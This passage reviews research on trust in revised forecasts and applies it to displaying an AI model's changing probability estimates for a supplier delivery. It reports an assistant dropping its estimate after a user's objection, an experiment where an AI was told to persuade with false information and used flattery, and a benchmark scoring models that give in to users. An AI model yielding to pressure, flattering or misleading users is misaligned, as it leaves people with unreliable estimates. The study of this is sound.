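The changes in these experiments were small and artificial. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, therefore repeated the task with forecasts based on historical records from many places in the eastern United States during a snowstorm on 9 February 2017. They analysed 398 students, who each made 130 decisions. When a forecast changed, it changed by almost 3 inches on average and by up to 8 inches. The researchers edited some records, for example by reversing the order of 19 pairs to include more falling forecasts.

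Half of the students saw only a predicted amount of snow. The others also saw the probability of at least 6 inches, which the researchers had adjusted to roughly match how often that much snow fell.

This time, larger changes slightly raised trust. Each extra inch of change reduced the odds of a lower trust rating by about 7%, while each extra inch of error increased them by 15%. Showing the probability reduced the odds of a lower rating by about 20%. Errors also lowered trust less among students who saw probabilities, with each extra inch raising the odds of a lower rating by 13%, compared with 17% for those who didn't.

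Probabilities also helped students make better decisions. For students who saw them, the odds of closing a school were about 44 times as high when closing was the better choice as when it wasn't, compared with about 23 times as high for students who didn't see them. But the gain in points was small. Probabilities reduced the expected loss per decision by 0.06 points, while closing a school lost a student 2 points.

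Half of the students in the first 2020 experiment also saw probabilities, which had no significant effect on trust. In that experiment, at least 6 inches fell half the time, whether the stated chance was 30% or 60%. The contrast between the two experiments suggests that a stated probability helps only if it is reasonably well calibrated, although they differed in other ways too.

### Why larger changes seemed to help

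The finding that larger changes raised trust is less secure than the finding about probabilities. Students were randomly assigned to see probabilities or not, and both groups saw the same forecasts. But the sizes of the changes came from the storm, and larger changes tended to come with a higher chance of at least 6 inches (a correlation of 0.67).

Burgeno and Joslyn found that each extra inch of change in a snow forecast raised the odds of students closing a school by 44%, but the students may have been responding partly to the final forecast rather than the change. Suppose one school's forecast rises from 2 inches to 3 and another's from 5 to 12. A student who ignores the earlier forecasts will keep the first school open and close the second, so the data will make it look as if the student responded to the larger change. The analysis controlled for whether closing was the better choice,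 but only by separating cases above a 33% chance of heavy snow from those below it. Among the cases above 33%, larger changes could still go with a 90% chance and smaller ones with a 40% chance.

The 2023 analysis of the students' uncertainty has the same problem, because it didn't adjust for the amount of snow in the forecast. The range of amounts that wouldn't surprise the students widened by 0.62 inches for each extra inch of change. In the first 2020 experiment, where changed and steady forecasts used the same amounts of snow, changes averaging 1.5 inches widened the range by only 0.18 inches, or about 0.12 per inch. Much of the larger figure may arise because people allow more room for error around 12 inches than around 3.

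Burgeno and Joslyn offer other reasons why changes might have raised trust. Of the changed forecasts, 61% had risen, and in 72% of those cases even more snow fell than the latest forecast predicted, so the outcome seemed to justify the change. Only 31% of the changes crossed the 6-inch mark, compared with at least half in the earlier experiments. People may also forgive an error more easily if an earlier change has shown them that the forecast is uncertain.

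Since all the forecasts were for one storm, their errors were probably related. If the storm had weakened unexpectedly, the same large upward revisions might have looked like mistakes. The finding that errors reduce trust more than changes do is much better supported, because it appears in all four experiments.

Two other limits make these results harder to apply to AI estimates. The participants were all psychology students at one university. They also saw only two forecasts for each event, so none of the experiments tested how people react to a flip-flop, such as an estimate that rises, falls and rises again.

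The cause of a change may also matter. Burgeno and Joslyn leave open whether people respond differently when a forecast changes because the weather is volatile than when it changes because the forecaster lacks skill. The buyer would similarly want to distinguish the rise after the dispatch notice from the drop after the complaint. If people judge a change mainly by its size, they will distrust the assistant too much for the first revision and too little for the second.

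Changing advice could also do more harm than changing a number. Burgeno and Joslyn cite a survey suggesting that conflicting evacuation orders before Hurricane Katrina contributed to some residents' decisions to stay. An assistant that first recommends ordering backup pumps and then recommends cancelling the order might lose more trust than one that only changes its percentage.

### Forecasts that disagree at the same time

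The buyer can also get different estimates by asking the same question in two separate chats. Su, Burgeno and Joslyn tested a similar situation in *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*. Their 349 students did the school-closure task with forecasts from two weather services, shown together on the day before the storm. The two forecasts either agreed exactly or differed by 2 inches, with one above the 6-inch mark and one below it. The researchers mainly analyzed trust in one of the services.

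Before the students learned the outcome, disagreement lowered their trust in that service only slightly, from 3.11 to 2.95 on the six-point scale. It lowered their confidence in their own decisions more, from 3.27 to 2.93. They also expected a wider range of outcomes and closed schools more often, in 63% of cases instead of 57%.

After the outcome, accuracy affected students' ratings far more than disagreement did. They rated the service at 3.51 when it had been right and 2.40 when it had been wrong, while disagreement had no significant overall effect. When the service was wrong, students trusted it slightly more if the other service had disagreed with it. Su and colleagues suggest that the disagreement had prepared them for a surprise.

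When the two services disagreed, the students' own estimates were close to the midpoint, with a slight lean towards the higher forecast. That was sensible, because each service was right in half of the disagreements in the main trials. In the third experiment of 2020, Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts were also each right in half of their disagreements, but students relied almost entirely on Tuesday's. People seem to average forecasts that arrive together and to treat a later forecast as a replacement for an earlier one, even when the later one has been no more accurate.

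Both habits work well for weather forecasts, and averaging is also reasonable for answers from several fresh chats that contain the same facts. Within one conversation, the order of the answers can mislead the buyer, who will probably treat a second estimate as an update even if nobody has added evidence since the first. Without new evidence, the two estimates are more like readings taken at the same time.

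### Expecting a change to continue

People also use a change to predict the next one. Hohle and Teigen (2015), in *Forecasting forecasts*, call this the *trend effect*. In their first study, 62 students in Oslo read about a climate scientist who had published a forecast in 2000 and revised it in 2013. For example, some read that the scientist had raised the probability of about 3°C of warming by 2100 from 60% to 70%, while others read that the scientist had lowered it from 80% to 70%. The students then guessed what the scientist would conclude ten years later.

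The table includes a later study in which students read about forecasts for Norway's grain harvest.

| What the expert predicted for 2100 | First forecast | Revised forecast | Average guess for the next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of about 3°C of warming | 60% | 70% | 75.4% |
| Probability of about 3°C of warming | 80% | 70% | 62.2% |
| Probability of a grain yield of at least 500 kg per 1,000 m² | 50% | 60% | 65% |
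| Probability of a grain yield of at least 500 kg per 1,000 m² | 70% | 60% | 48% |
| Rise in sea level | 20 cm | 40 cm | 50.1 cm |
| Rise in sea level | 60 cm | 40 cm | 36.9 cm |

The forecasts in each pair have the same current value and differ only in their history. On average, people expected an estimate that had changed to keep moving in the same direction. In all the studies where people predicted the next forecast, only 2% to 22% of each group expected it to match the latest one.

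People may expect a trend in forecasts to continue because they think experts change their minds too slowly. To test this, Hohle and Teigen told some of their 243 American participants that the forecasts came from a computer model. About 68% of them expected the trend to continue, compared with 73% of those who read about a human scientist, and the difference wasn't significant.

In another study, 210 Americans read about the risk of an earthquake in fictional cities. In one city the risk had risen from 20% to 35% in two weeks, and in another it had fallen from 60% to 45%. Among people who read about only one city, 70% expected the rising risk to rise further and 75% expected the falling risk to fall further. The most common guess was another change of 15 points, which would take the first city to 50% and the second to 30%, reversing which city had the higher risk.

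Hohle and Teigen suggest that people confuse a change in a prediction with a change in the thing it describes. If melting ice had raised the sea by 20 cm, it would be reasonable to expect it to rise further, but the sea does not move when a scientist raises a prediction by 20 cm. The wording of the questions may also have contributed, since people tend to assume that researchers mention an earlier forecast because it is relevant.

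### How robust the trend effect is

*When probabilities change* (Hohle and Teigen, 2018) reports four later studies of what might stop people from expecting a trend. People still expected one when they were asked to consider reasons for the revision, and when the two forecasts were attributed to different experts. But the effect disappeared when they saw an earlier forecast that broke the trend, as in the sequence 70%, 60%, 70%.

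That last result is especially relevant to conversations with an AI like the buyer's, in which the estimate rose, fell and rose again. A buyer who had seen only 60% and then 75% might expect the next estimate to be higher, but 60%, 75%, 40% and 70% form no obvious trend. An assistant or app that displayed only the last two estimates could make it look as if there were one.

The direction of a revision can also affect how likely the event itself seems. Hohle and Teigen describe an earlier experiment in which people were more convinced of a suspect's guilt when a criminal profiler had raised the probability of guilt to a given level than when the profiler had lowered it to the same level. The University of Toronto's *What's the likelihood of THAT happening?* reports similar research by Sam Maglio and Evan Polman, in which a 30% chance felt more likely after an upward revision than after a downward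 one.

Maglio and Polman also found that revising a forecast affects people's choices. Pacific Standard's *How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making* describes an experiment at a farmers' market in which shoppers learned the chance that an expensive wine was defective. A slight upward revision of that chance led them to choose a much cheaper wine of lower quality.

Evidence about worry is less consistent. In one of the 2015 studies, Hohle and Teigen told 78 students that three mountains had the same moderate landslide risk, which had previously been low at one, moderate at another and high at the third. When asked which residents would be most worried, 61% chose those whose risk had risen and 28% those whose risk had fallen. But about as many students said a landslide would surprise them more after a rise in risk as said it would after a fall. In the earthquake study, people who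 read about a single city were not significantly more worried when its risk had risen.

The snow experiments also seem to conflict with the trend effect. If the students had expected trends to continue, they would often have predicted more snow than Tuesday's forecast after a rise and less after a fall. In the first experiment of 2020, only 10% of estimates after a rise and 12% after a fall went past Tuesday's forecast in the same direction. In the third, only 4% and 8% did.

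The difference may come from the questions. Hohle and Teigen usually asked about an expert's next forecast, often ten years away, while the snow students estimated an actual outcome one day away and then learned the result. People might expect a forecaster to keep revising in the same direction without applying that expectation to their own estimate of the event. The students also had money at stake and could see that trends often failed to continue. The trend effect is well established for predictions of forecasts, but people may rely on trends less when they get regular feedback.

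### When a trend is a useful clue

By the martingale property, a revision by a rational forecaster is no reason to expect another in the same direction. The most likely next estimate can still be slightly higher than the present one if a rare setback could lower it enough to balance the likely rise, as in the customs-hold example. But the participants in Hohle and Teigen's studies expected rises without any information about such a setback.

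A trend is useful when the forecaster underreacts. Suppose a forecaster who has new evidence moves only a fraction k of the way towards the estimate that the evidence supports. If the gap is G, the revision is kG, and a gap of (1 − k)G remains. Without further evidence, the next revision will close the same fraction of what is left, which is k(1 − k)G. Therefore

expected next revision = (1 − k) × last revision

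New evidence can push the next estimate either way, but if the forecaster can't predict its direction, it doesn't change this average.

If a forecaster moves only halfway toward what the evidence supports each time, k is 0.5. A revision from 60% to 70% then means that the evidence supports 80%, so the next estimate should be 75%. Hohle and Teigen's students guessed 75.4%, which would have been an excellent guess for a forecaster this slow, such as one who holds back part of each change for fear of having to reverse it.

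A rational forecaster has a k of 1, so the expected next revision is zero. A forecaster who overreacts has a k above 1, and the next revision is expected to go in the opposite direction from the last. If the assistant overreacted to the dispatch notice with a k of 1.5, its estimate should have risen from 60% to only 70%, instead of 75%. The expected next estimate would then be 67.5%, because the assistant would also overreact when correcting the 5-point error. Anyone who expected the rise to continue would have been even further above 70% than the assistant was.

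In the 2017 snowstorm, most places where the forecast had risen got even more snow than the latest forecast predicted, so extending the trend would usually have helped the students in the 2023 experiment. But one storm doesn't show that trends are reliable in general, because forecasters who reacted correctly on average would still underestimate some storms across a wide area.

AI estimates can change too little or too much, depending on the model and the evidence. Yuan and colleagues found that small models changed their estimates too little after a single news item, while Akke and colleagues found that newer, larger models overreacted to experimental results. The buyer doesn't know which pattern applies to this assistant and this notice, so the best guess is that the next estimate will equal the last well-supported one.

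The trend effect could easily change the buyer's decision, even if the evidence and the current estimate are the same. Suppose the assistant's current estimate is 70% and the buyer orders backup pumps below 66.7%. If the estimate has risen from 60%, a buyer who reasons like the students in Oslo will expect about 75% next and feel safe. If it has fallen from 80%, the buyer will expect about 62% and may order the pumps now.

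### How a revision affects judgments of the forecaster

The direction of a revision can also affect what people think of the forecaster. In *Trusting an uncertain forecaster*, Løhre, Teigen and Hohle (2015) asked people to judge experts who had revised a range of possible climate change, such as 1.4 to 3.1°C of warming. People trusted an expert more if the new range was narrower than the old one. This is understandable because learning usually reduces uncertainty, but some evidence should widen a range, and an expert who honestly widens it may lose trust. An assistant that lowers its estimate from 75% to 60% after reading about a customs strike could lose trust in the same way.

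Hohle and Teigen (2018) also report that when two forecasters gave different probabilities, people thought they agreed more if both had revised in the same direction. Two assistants that had each raised their estimates might therefore seem to support each other even if one now gave 45% and the other 75%.

People can also misjudge the accuracy of a forecast that has changed. Hohle and Teigen compared a forecaster who had lowered a probability from 50% to 40% with one who had given a single forecast of 40%. If the event then happened, people judged the lowered forecast to be less accurate, although both final forecasts have a Brier score of 0.36. The initial 50% forecast had a better (lower) score of 0.25. People seem to have held the change against the forecaster because it went the wrong way, even when the evidence at the time might have justified it.

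## How to show a revised AI estimate

The students in the snow experiments found out after every decision how much snow had fallen, so they could learn how far to trust the forecasts. The buyer won't know for eleven days whether the pumps arrive on time, and even then one delivery is weak evidence about whether 70% was a good estimate. Many people who ask an AI for a probability are in the same position, and without feedback they are poor judges of the AI's reliability.

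### Trust without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people come to rely on an AI's advice. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the researchers told the AI to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, they told it to argue against the participant's own answer.

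The table shows how many participants adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, and others didn't.

| Fifth question | AI's record on the first four | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Participant was unsure | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Participant was unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
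| Participant was right and confident | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Participant was right and confident | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times (the difference between 38% and 48% wasn't statistically significant). Participants relied on the AI heavily from the beginning, and only evidence of mistakes reduced that reliance. In the first experiment, talking to the AI raised their average confidence on the fifth question from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

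Unlike an ordinary assistant, the AI in these experiments had instructions to persuade people, with false information if necessary. Most of the participants were psychology students, and most of the conversations used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. But the results still make it unlikely that the buyer will sense which of four estimates is the bad one.

Feedback doesn't always change people's opinion of an AI. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used AI answers about grammar, travel plans and images. After each answer, participants learned whether it was right and rated how likely the AI was to be right in future. The rating didn't change in 67.3% of trials.

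Biswas and colleagues compared the ratings with a Bayesian benchmark. Suppose someone's opening opinion of the AI is p₀ and carries as much weight as S observed answers. After c right answers and f wrong ones, the rating should be

(S × p₀ + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

With an initial opinion of 70% and a weight of 10, one wrong answer should lower the rating to 7 ÷ 11, or 64%, and one right answer should raise it to 8 ÷ 11, or 73%. On average, ratings moved about half as far as the benchmark (a slope of 0.494). Among ratings that changed, the slope was 0.949. The higher figure doesn't prove that people learn well, because it excludes unchanged ratings. People whose ratings didn't change may still have learned something, since a person who rounds to the nearest 10 would report 70% both before and after one right answer.

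*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) found that trust recovers slowly once it has fallen. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence percentage. They bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer was right, then learned the result. The questions had invented premises so that nobody could look up the answers. After ten answers with sensible confidence figures, one group saw five wrong answers with confidence of 70% or more. That group then bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for people who saw only sensible figures, and was still betting less in the last 20 rounds. Right answers with too little confidence reduced trust less.

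These results are compatible. Biswas and colleagues found that ratings were more likely to change when the feedback was further from what the person expected, and five confident errors in a row are very surprising. People may overlook many small faults in an AI's estimates but distrust the AI for a long time after a few glaring ones.

### Confident and hesitant wording

The tone of an answer also affects how much people change their minds. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 American adults to rate claims from 0 to 100, read an AI's response and rate the claims again. Half the claims were factual and half were opinions. They kept the content of each response the same but made its tone hesitant ("I'm not sure"), neutral or confident ("undoubtedly").

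Neutral responses moved people an average of 15.6 points towards the AI's position, confident ones 13.2 and hesitant ones 10.6. Neutral wording also made people more likely to switch sides than hesitant wording did, while confident wording made no significant difference. The AI was always right on the factual claims, so people who discounted a hesitant answer about one of them discounted a correct answer.

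Participants also misread which side the AI was on in 9.8% of trials. When they did, they moved away from its actual position 75% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. A bare "70%" is easy to misread in the same way, because the buyer has been thinking about the chances of both on-time and late delivery. The message should name the event next to the number. The number can also convey the uncertainty, so the wording around it can stay neutral.

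None of these studies tested an AI that revised a stated probability during a conversation. The advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments displayed no confidence figures, and Dhuliawala and colleagues gave one percentage per question. Wu and colleagues showed one response per claim, and Biswas and colleagues studied ratings of the AI's accuracy in general. Applying these results, or those on weather forecasts, to a revised estimate therefore takes some guesswork.

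### Whether to show the earlier estimates

Earlier estimates can contain information missing from the latest one. The ECMWF guide for forecasters gives an example from Volkel in the Netherlands, using three successive forecasts of whether more than 2 mm of rain would fall on a given day. The table shows how often it did.

| Two earlier forecasts | Latest forecast: rain | Latest forecast: no rain |
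|---|---|---|
| Both no rain | 36% | 6% |
| Rain, then no rain | 44% | 15% |
| No rain, then rain | 47% | 22% |
| Both rain | 74% | 30% |

Each forecast came from a single model run that predicted either rain or no rain, so someone who saw only the latest one couldn't tell a 36% chance of rain from a 74% chance. A good probability estimate, however, would already reflect most of what the earlier runs showed. The guide adds that agreement between two forecasts counts for less when they are closely related, as successive answers in one conversation are.

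Showing earlier estimates also has drawbacks. In the snow experiments, people trusted forecasts slightly less when they had seen them change. An old number can skew a decision, as the 40% would if the buyer averaged it with the others.

In a chat window, the buyer can scroll up to see every estimate, but the app can choose which ones to put beside the new one. Showing only the last two would mislead the buyer here, because 40% followed by 70% looks like a rising trend. Adding the 75% from before the buyer's objection shows that the estimate has mostly gone back to where it was.

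For longer conversations, a sensible design would show the current estimate prominently and keep the full list one tap away, with a short note beside each figure on what came before it. The app shouldn't delete the 40% from the list, because the buyer may have acted on it and a record without it would make the assistant look steadier than it is.

### Giving the reason for the change

A reason lets the buyer check the revision. If the reason is "The notice gives four working days in transit", the buyer can check the notice in a few seconds. Reasons also persuade people. In the study by Wu and colleagues, responses with more facts, sources and statistics moved people further towards the AI's position.

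But reasons also persuade people of things that aren't true. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI argued for a wrong answer to a question that participants had confidently got right. A bare hint such as "The correct answer is A" persuaded 17% of them, and a conversation persuaded 42%. People are better at resisting false arguments on subjects they feel sure about. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when people had been 90% confident, the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. When people had been 50% confident, the difference was only about 1 point.

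The buyer knows the supplier but probably knows little about customs, so a fluent paragraph about customs procedures would raise the buyer's confidence whether or not it was correct. The reason given for the revised estimate should be short and point to something the buyer can look up, such as the line in the dispatch notice, rather than explain how freight works in general.

The assistant might also give a reason that didn't cause the change. For example, it might lower its estimate from 75% to 40% after the objection and cite customs delays, even though it had that information from the start. An app can test for this by asking the model the same question again without the objection. If the answer stays near 75%, the objection caused the drop, whatever reason the assistant gave. This is a simple version of Guo and Cui's comparison of conversations with and without pressure. Because answers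 vary at random, the app should ask the question several times both with and without the objection.

### Ranges and how far the estimate may move

A range such as "66% to 74%" could describe how much the answers vary when the app asks the same question repeatedly. It could also describe where the estimate may go after customs decides, and should then be much wider. The buyer can't use the range unless the app explains which of these it describes.

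A range also makes no difference to a decision the buyer has to make immediately. If the right figure is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, the pumps will arrive on time in 70% of such cases, the same as if the figure were certainly 70%.

Still, a range may help people judge the source. Jones and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 in which Yaniv and Kleinberger had people guess the dates of historical events, with help from advisers who each gave a best guess and a range. Participants learned to tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. One possible reason is that a range as wide as 1100 to 2020 shows that the adviser doesn't know much. A range based on an AI's repeated answers would be a less clear sign of ignorance, because all the answers can share the same mistake.

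It would be more useful to tell the buyer how much the estimate may still change and what would change it. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 75% chance that customs will release the pumps by Thursday. If the pumps are released by then, the estimate for on-time delivery will rise to 85%, and if not, it will fall to 25%. These figures are consistent with the current estimate of 70%, since 0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × 25% = 70%.

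With the prices from the earlier example, backup pumps cost $2,000 today or $3,000 later, and a late delivery without them costs $6,000. A buyer who sees only "70%" should not order backup pumps today, because the expected loss is 0.3 × $6,000 = $1,800. If the buyer then forgets about the matter, that is the expected cost. A buyer who knows to check on Thursday can still order the pumps if customs has not released the shipment. The expected cost is then

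0.25 × $3,000 + 0.75 × 0.15 × $6,000 = $1,425

The extra sentence is worth $375 to the buyer if its figures are sound. A vague warning that "this estimate may change" is worth much less, because it omits the date to check and the fact that the estimate will probably rise modestly, with a small chance of collapse.

The main objection is that the assistant may be making up the figures, because it has no record of similar orders to base them on. All three could be wrong even if they average to 70%. They are still easier to challenge than a single number, because the buyer can ask a freight agent how often customs holds such a shipment.

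### Marking a change that followed an objection

When the buyer wrote "I still don't believe it," the best response would have been to keep the estimate at 75% and explain that nothing about the order had changed. If the assistant has already lowered the estimate, the next best response is to label the drop as a reaction to the buyer's objection.

People are unlikely to notice by themselves that an AI's stated confidence is too high or too low. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had people identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. In one group, the AI's stated confidence averaged 80%, and only 26% of participants recognised that this was too high. In another, it averaged 60%, and 29% recognised that this was too low. The AI's help raised accuracy by 7.2 points in the first group and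 6.5 in the second, compared with 11.9 in a third group that saw well-calibrated figures.

In a second experiment, the researchers told participants in advance how the AI's confidence was off and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters then recognised the problem. But they also trusted the AI's answers less and rejected correct advice, so their results didn't significantly improve. A label on the supplier estimate could backfire in the same way if a buyer reads that the assistant gave in to an objection and ignores the 70% as well.

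Li and colleagues, however, told participants that the AI's confidence was wrong in general and left them to work out what to do about any particular figure. A label on the 40% would instead discredit only that number and give its replacement. This ought to do less harm to trust in the 70%, but only an experiment could confirm it.

Labels could also discourage useful objections. A buyer who points out that the supplier closes on Fridays has given the assistant a fact, and the estimate should change. If the app marks every change after a disagreement as suspect, the buyer may stop correcting the assistant's mistakes. The label should therefore depend on whether the message contained any information about the event, not on whether it was angry or polite.

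### Should an app smooth its revisions or hold them back?

A developer could avoid many of these problems by making the displayed estimate change less. Weather forecasters have argued for years about whether to do this with their forecasts. In an interview in *Increasing trust in medium-range weather forecasts* (Persson and Riddaway, 2011), Anders Persson, who wrote ECMWF's user guide, makes the case for it. He accepts that a weather model's forecasts have to jump if they are to improve, but sees no reason to pass the jumps on to the public. People take five days to find out that a five-day forecast was bad, but they notice a jump immediately and conclude that the previous forecast must have been wrong. Persson suspects that many complaints about bad forecasts are really about jumpy ones.

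The ECMWF guide also permits some damping, because a customer who trusts the forecaster is more likely to take the right action in the end. It acknowledges that the next model run may move even further, and the forecaster would then have to catch up.

In March 2017, as a snowstorm approached the Northeast, the US National Weather Service held back a revision to its forecast. Associated Press broke the news that forecasters had kept their blizzard forecasts for New York and other cities although their computer models showed less snow. Claims Journal (2017) reports that the forecast for New York stayed at 18 to 24 inches and that about 7 fell. Greg Carbin, who defended the decision for the Weather Service, said that a late downgrade might have led people to think the danger was over when ice and sleet still threatened the cities. Bob Henson, a meteorologist at the private company Weather Underground,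 said that dramatic changes in a forecast, the "windshield wiper effect", only hurt the public.

Satterfield (2017), in *Properly Communicating Uncertainty Is Just as Important as Making A Good Forecast*, drew on 37 years of forecasting to argue that keeping the forecast was a mistake in this case but would usually be right. One storm can't settle whether it usually would be, but Carbin's concern was about two different dangers, and forecasters could have addressed it by announcing less snow and more ice. Holding back the change also caused a controversy when the public found out, a poor result for a policy meant to protect trust. The snow experiments also support announcing changes, because errors reduced trust more than changes did. Burgeno and Joslyn conclude that forecasters shouldn't sacrifice accuracy for consistency.

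### The windstorm of October 2016

People may not hear about a downgraded forecast even after it is published. In October 2016, the remains of Typhoon Songda were heading for Washington State. On Tuesday and Wednesday, successive model runs predicted a storm as deep as the Columbus Day Storm of 1962, and newspapers ran many stories about that disaster. On Thursday, almost all the models changed to predicting a much weaker and smaller storm for Saturday.

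The Weather Service's Seattle office published the new odds that morning. It gave a one-in-three chance that the storm's centre would cross the Washington coast and cause a historic windstorm, and a two-in-three chance that it would pass further out and bring the Seattle area the sort of wind it gets a couple of times each season. The centre passed further out, about 60 miles west of where most models had put it, and gusts over Seattle were mostly 30 to 40 mph. Gusts on the coast were in the 60s and 70s, and Associated Press (2016) reported that thousands of people in the region still had no power on Sunday.

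The Seattle meteorologist Cliff Mass says the downgrade never properly reached the public. In *A Deeper Look at Saturday's Storm* (2016), he recalls that some of the media kept predicting another Columbus Day Storm, shoppers stripped stores bare, and organisations cancelled events even for hours when there was no threat. The alarming forecast had already been out for two days, and a careful paragraph of odds was not enough to correct the impression it had left.

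Two days of agreement between the early forecast runs probably made things worse by making the threat look more certain than it was. The trend in later forecasts was also a poor guide. CW3E (2016), a research centre in San Diego that studies extreme weather in the western United States, found that the American global model's predicted track moved closer to the shore as the storm approached, but the storm stayed offshore.

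Damping the forecast would have toned down Tuesday's warning, which proved too strong, but it would also have prolonged the false alarm on Thursday. *A Short Comment About the Storm* (Mass, 2016) blames the communication of uncertainty more than the models. The ensembles showed a wide spread of possible storms on Tuesday and Wednesday, but forecasters didn't stress this enough. Mass recommends that forecasters give the full set of probabilities instead of only the worst case or the most likely one.

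An AI's outdated estimate can spread in the same way. The buyer may have copied the 40% into an email to the factory manager, who will never see the assistant's next message. When the assistant gives a new estimate, it should say which estimate it is replacing, so the buyer knows there is something to correct.

### When smoothing helps and when it hides information

Suppose an app moves its displayed figure only halfway to each new estimate. If the estimates vary at random with a standard deviation of 4 points, the displayed figure's standard deviation will eventually be only 2.3, which improves the expected Brier score by about 0.001. But if real evidence moves the estimate by 30 points, the displayed figure will at first be 15 points behind. That worsens the expected score by 0.15² = 0.0225, about 20 times the improvement from reducing the noise.

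The table shows the supplier conversation under this rule and under another that excludes any change made without a reason related to the pumps. All three versions start at 60%.

| How the app sets the displayed figure | After the dispatch notice | After the objection | After the date check | Flip-Flop Index (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows every estimate | 75% | 40% | 70% | 22.5 |
| Moves halfway to each new estimate | 68% | 54% | 62% | 7.8 |
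| Moves only for a reason related to the pumps | 75% | 75% | 70% | 2.5 |

Moving halfway cuts the Flip-Flop Index by two-thirds and makes the assistant look much more reliable. But the final figure of 62% still includes part of the drop after the objection and only part of the correction. It is below the two-thirds threshold, so the buyer would order backup pumps that the 70% estimate doesn't justify. Requiring a reason produces the steadiest figures and loses no evidence. The difficulty is that the app has to recognise a good reason, for instance by rerunning the question without the objection.

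Smoothing an estimate by averaging it with earlier ones works when the random error in each estimate is large compared with the new information it contains. Persson reports that averaging the last three or four single forecasts from a weather model makes them more accurate, and reduces their jumpiness about three times as much as their error. Single runs that forecast several days ahead contain large random errors, and twelve hours of new observations reduce the uncertainty only a little.

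An app can also reduce noise without delaying the effect of new information by asking the model the same question several times at each turn and displaying the average, much as a forecaster can follow the ensemble mean. All of those answers reflect the dispatch notice, whereas an average over time includes estimates made before it arrived.

Another option is to keep the displayed figure unchanged until the estimate has moved by more than random variation would explain, say 10 points. The app should measure the change from the displayed figure. If it compared each estimate with the previous one, ten rises of 3 points would never appear. The rule also needs an exception near a decision threshold, because a real drop from 68% to 65% is small but would change what the buyer should do.

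### A message for the buyer

When the estimate rose from 40% to 70%, a typical assistant might have written, "You're right to double-check! Looking at the dates again, I'd say about 70%." The buyer could use something like this instead:

> **The pumps have a 70% chance of arriving by Friday of next week.** This replaces the 40% estimate, which is best disregarded because it followed your doubts about the delivery and not any new information about the order. The new estimate is close to the 75% given after you shared the dispatch notice. The notice allows four working days for transit, and customs takes one or two more, which leaves some slack unless customs holds the pumps. There is about a 75% chance that customs will release them by Thursday. If that happens, the chance of on-time delivery will rise to about 85%. If not, it will fall to about 25%, so it would be worth checking again then.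 There is no record of how accurate these estimates have been for similar orders.

The table marks a part of the message as "untested" if neither the snow experiments nor the studies of AI users by Jones, Biswas, Wu, Dhuliawala, Li and their colleagues compared messages with and without it.

| Part of the message | Why it is there | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The percentage, with the event named | It gives the buyer a figure to compare with the two-thirds threshold and makes the direction clear | Stated probabilities improved decisions about snow; naming the event is untested |
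| Neutral wording | Hesitant wording leads people to discount an answer | Tested by Wu and colleagues, but without percentages or revisions |
| "This replaces the 40% estimate" | People may still be acting on the old figure | Untested; based on the 2016 windstorm |
| The cause of the 40% | It stops the buyer from treating the drop as evidence | Untested; the results of Li and colleagues suggest that it could reduce trust in the 70% too |
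| The earlier 75% | It prevents the change from looking like a rising trend | Tested by Hohle and Teigen with other forecasts, but not with an AI |
| The transit and customs times | The buyer can check them | More detail persuaded people in the study by Wu and colleagues; whether it helps them spot a bad revision is untested |
| The two possible figures for Thursday | They tell the buyer when to look again and what could change the decision | Calculation; whether people use such figures well is untested |
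| The missing track record | People tend to trust an AI heavily from the start | Untested |

The message gives no range because a range based on repeated answers would make the 70% look more certain than it is. On a phone, the screen could show only the first paragraph, and readers could tap to see the rest.

It also doesn't praise the buyer for being careful, since praise would add no information about the pumps and might sway the buyer. Jones and colleagues analysed thousands of conversations and found that flattery was the only tactic in the AI's opening message that predicted whether the person would come round to its answer, after allowing for whether that answer was right. They didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

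## How to evaluate a stream of AI estimates

A well-worded message does little for the buyer if the assistant revises its estimates badly, so a developer has to test the revisions themselves. Counting how often the assistant changes its answer is a poor test, because an assistant that never read the dispatch notice would make the fewest changes.

### Counting changed answers

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) showed in *FIGS* how misleading such a count can be. Their benchmark puts AI models through conversations with a simulated user, who brings valid new evidence partway through in 55 of the scenarios. They ran these 55 scenarios with GPT-5.6-Luna and applied the counting method of SYCON Bench, a 2025 benchmark that records each time a model changes sides. An AI judge also checked each whole conversation for flattery, unfair weighing of evidence and other ways of giving in to the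 user.

| | Judge found no fault | Judge found a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Luna changed sides (25 conversations) | 14 | 11 |
| Luna didn't change sides (30 conversations) | 21 | 9 |

In 14 of the 25 conversations with a flip, Luna responded exactly as the evidence warranted. The other 11 contained faults, but these were unrelated to the change of side. In nine more conversations, Luna steadily accommodated the user without changing sides, so counting flips missed them. SYCON was designed for conversations without valid evidence, where a flip is more likely to be a failure. In these 55 conversations, flips were little help in identifying faults, since the judge found faults in 44% of the conversations with a flip and 30% of those without.

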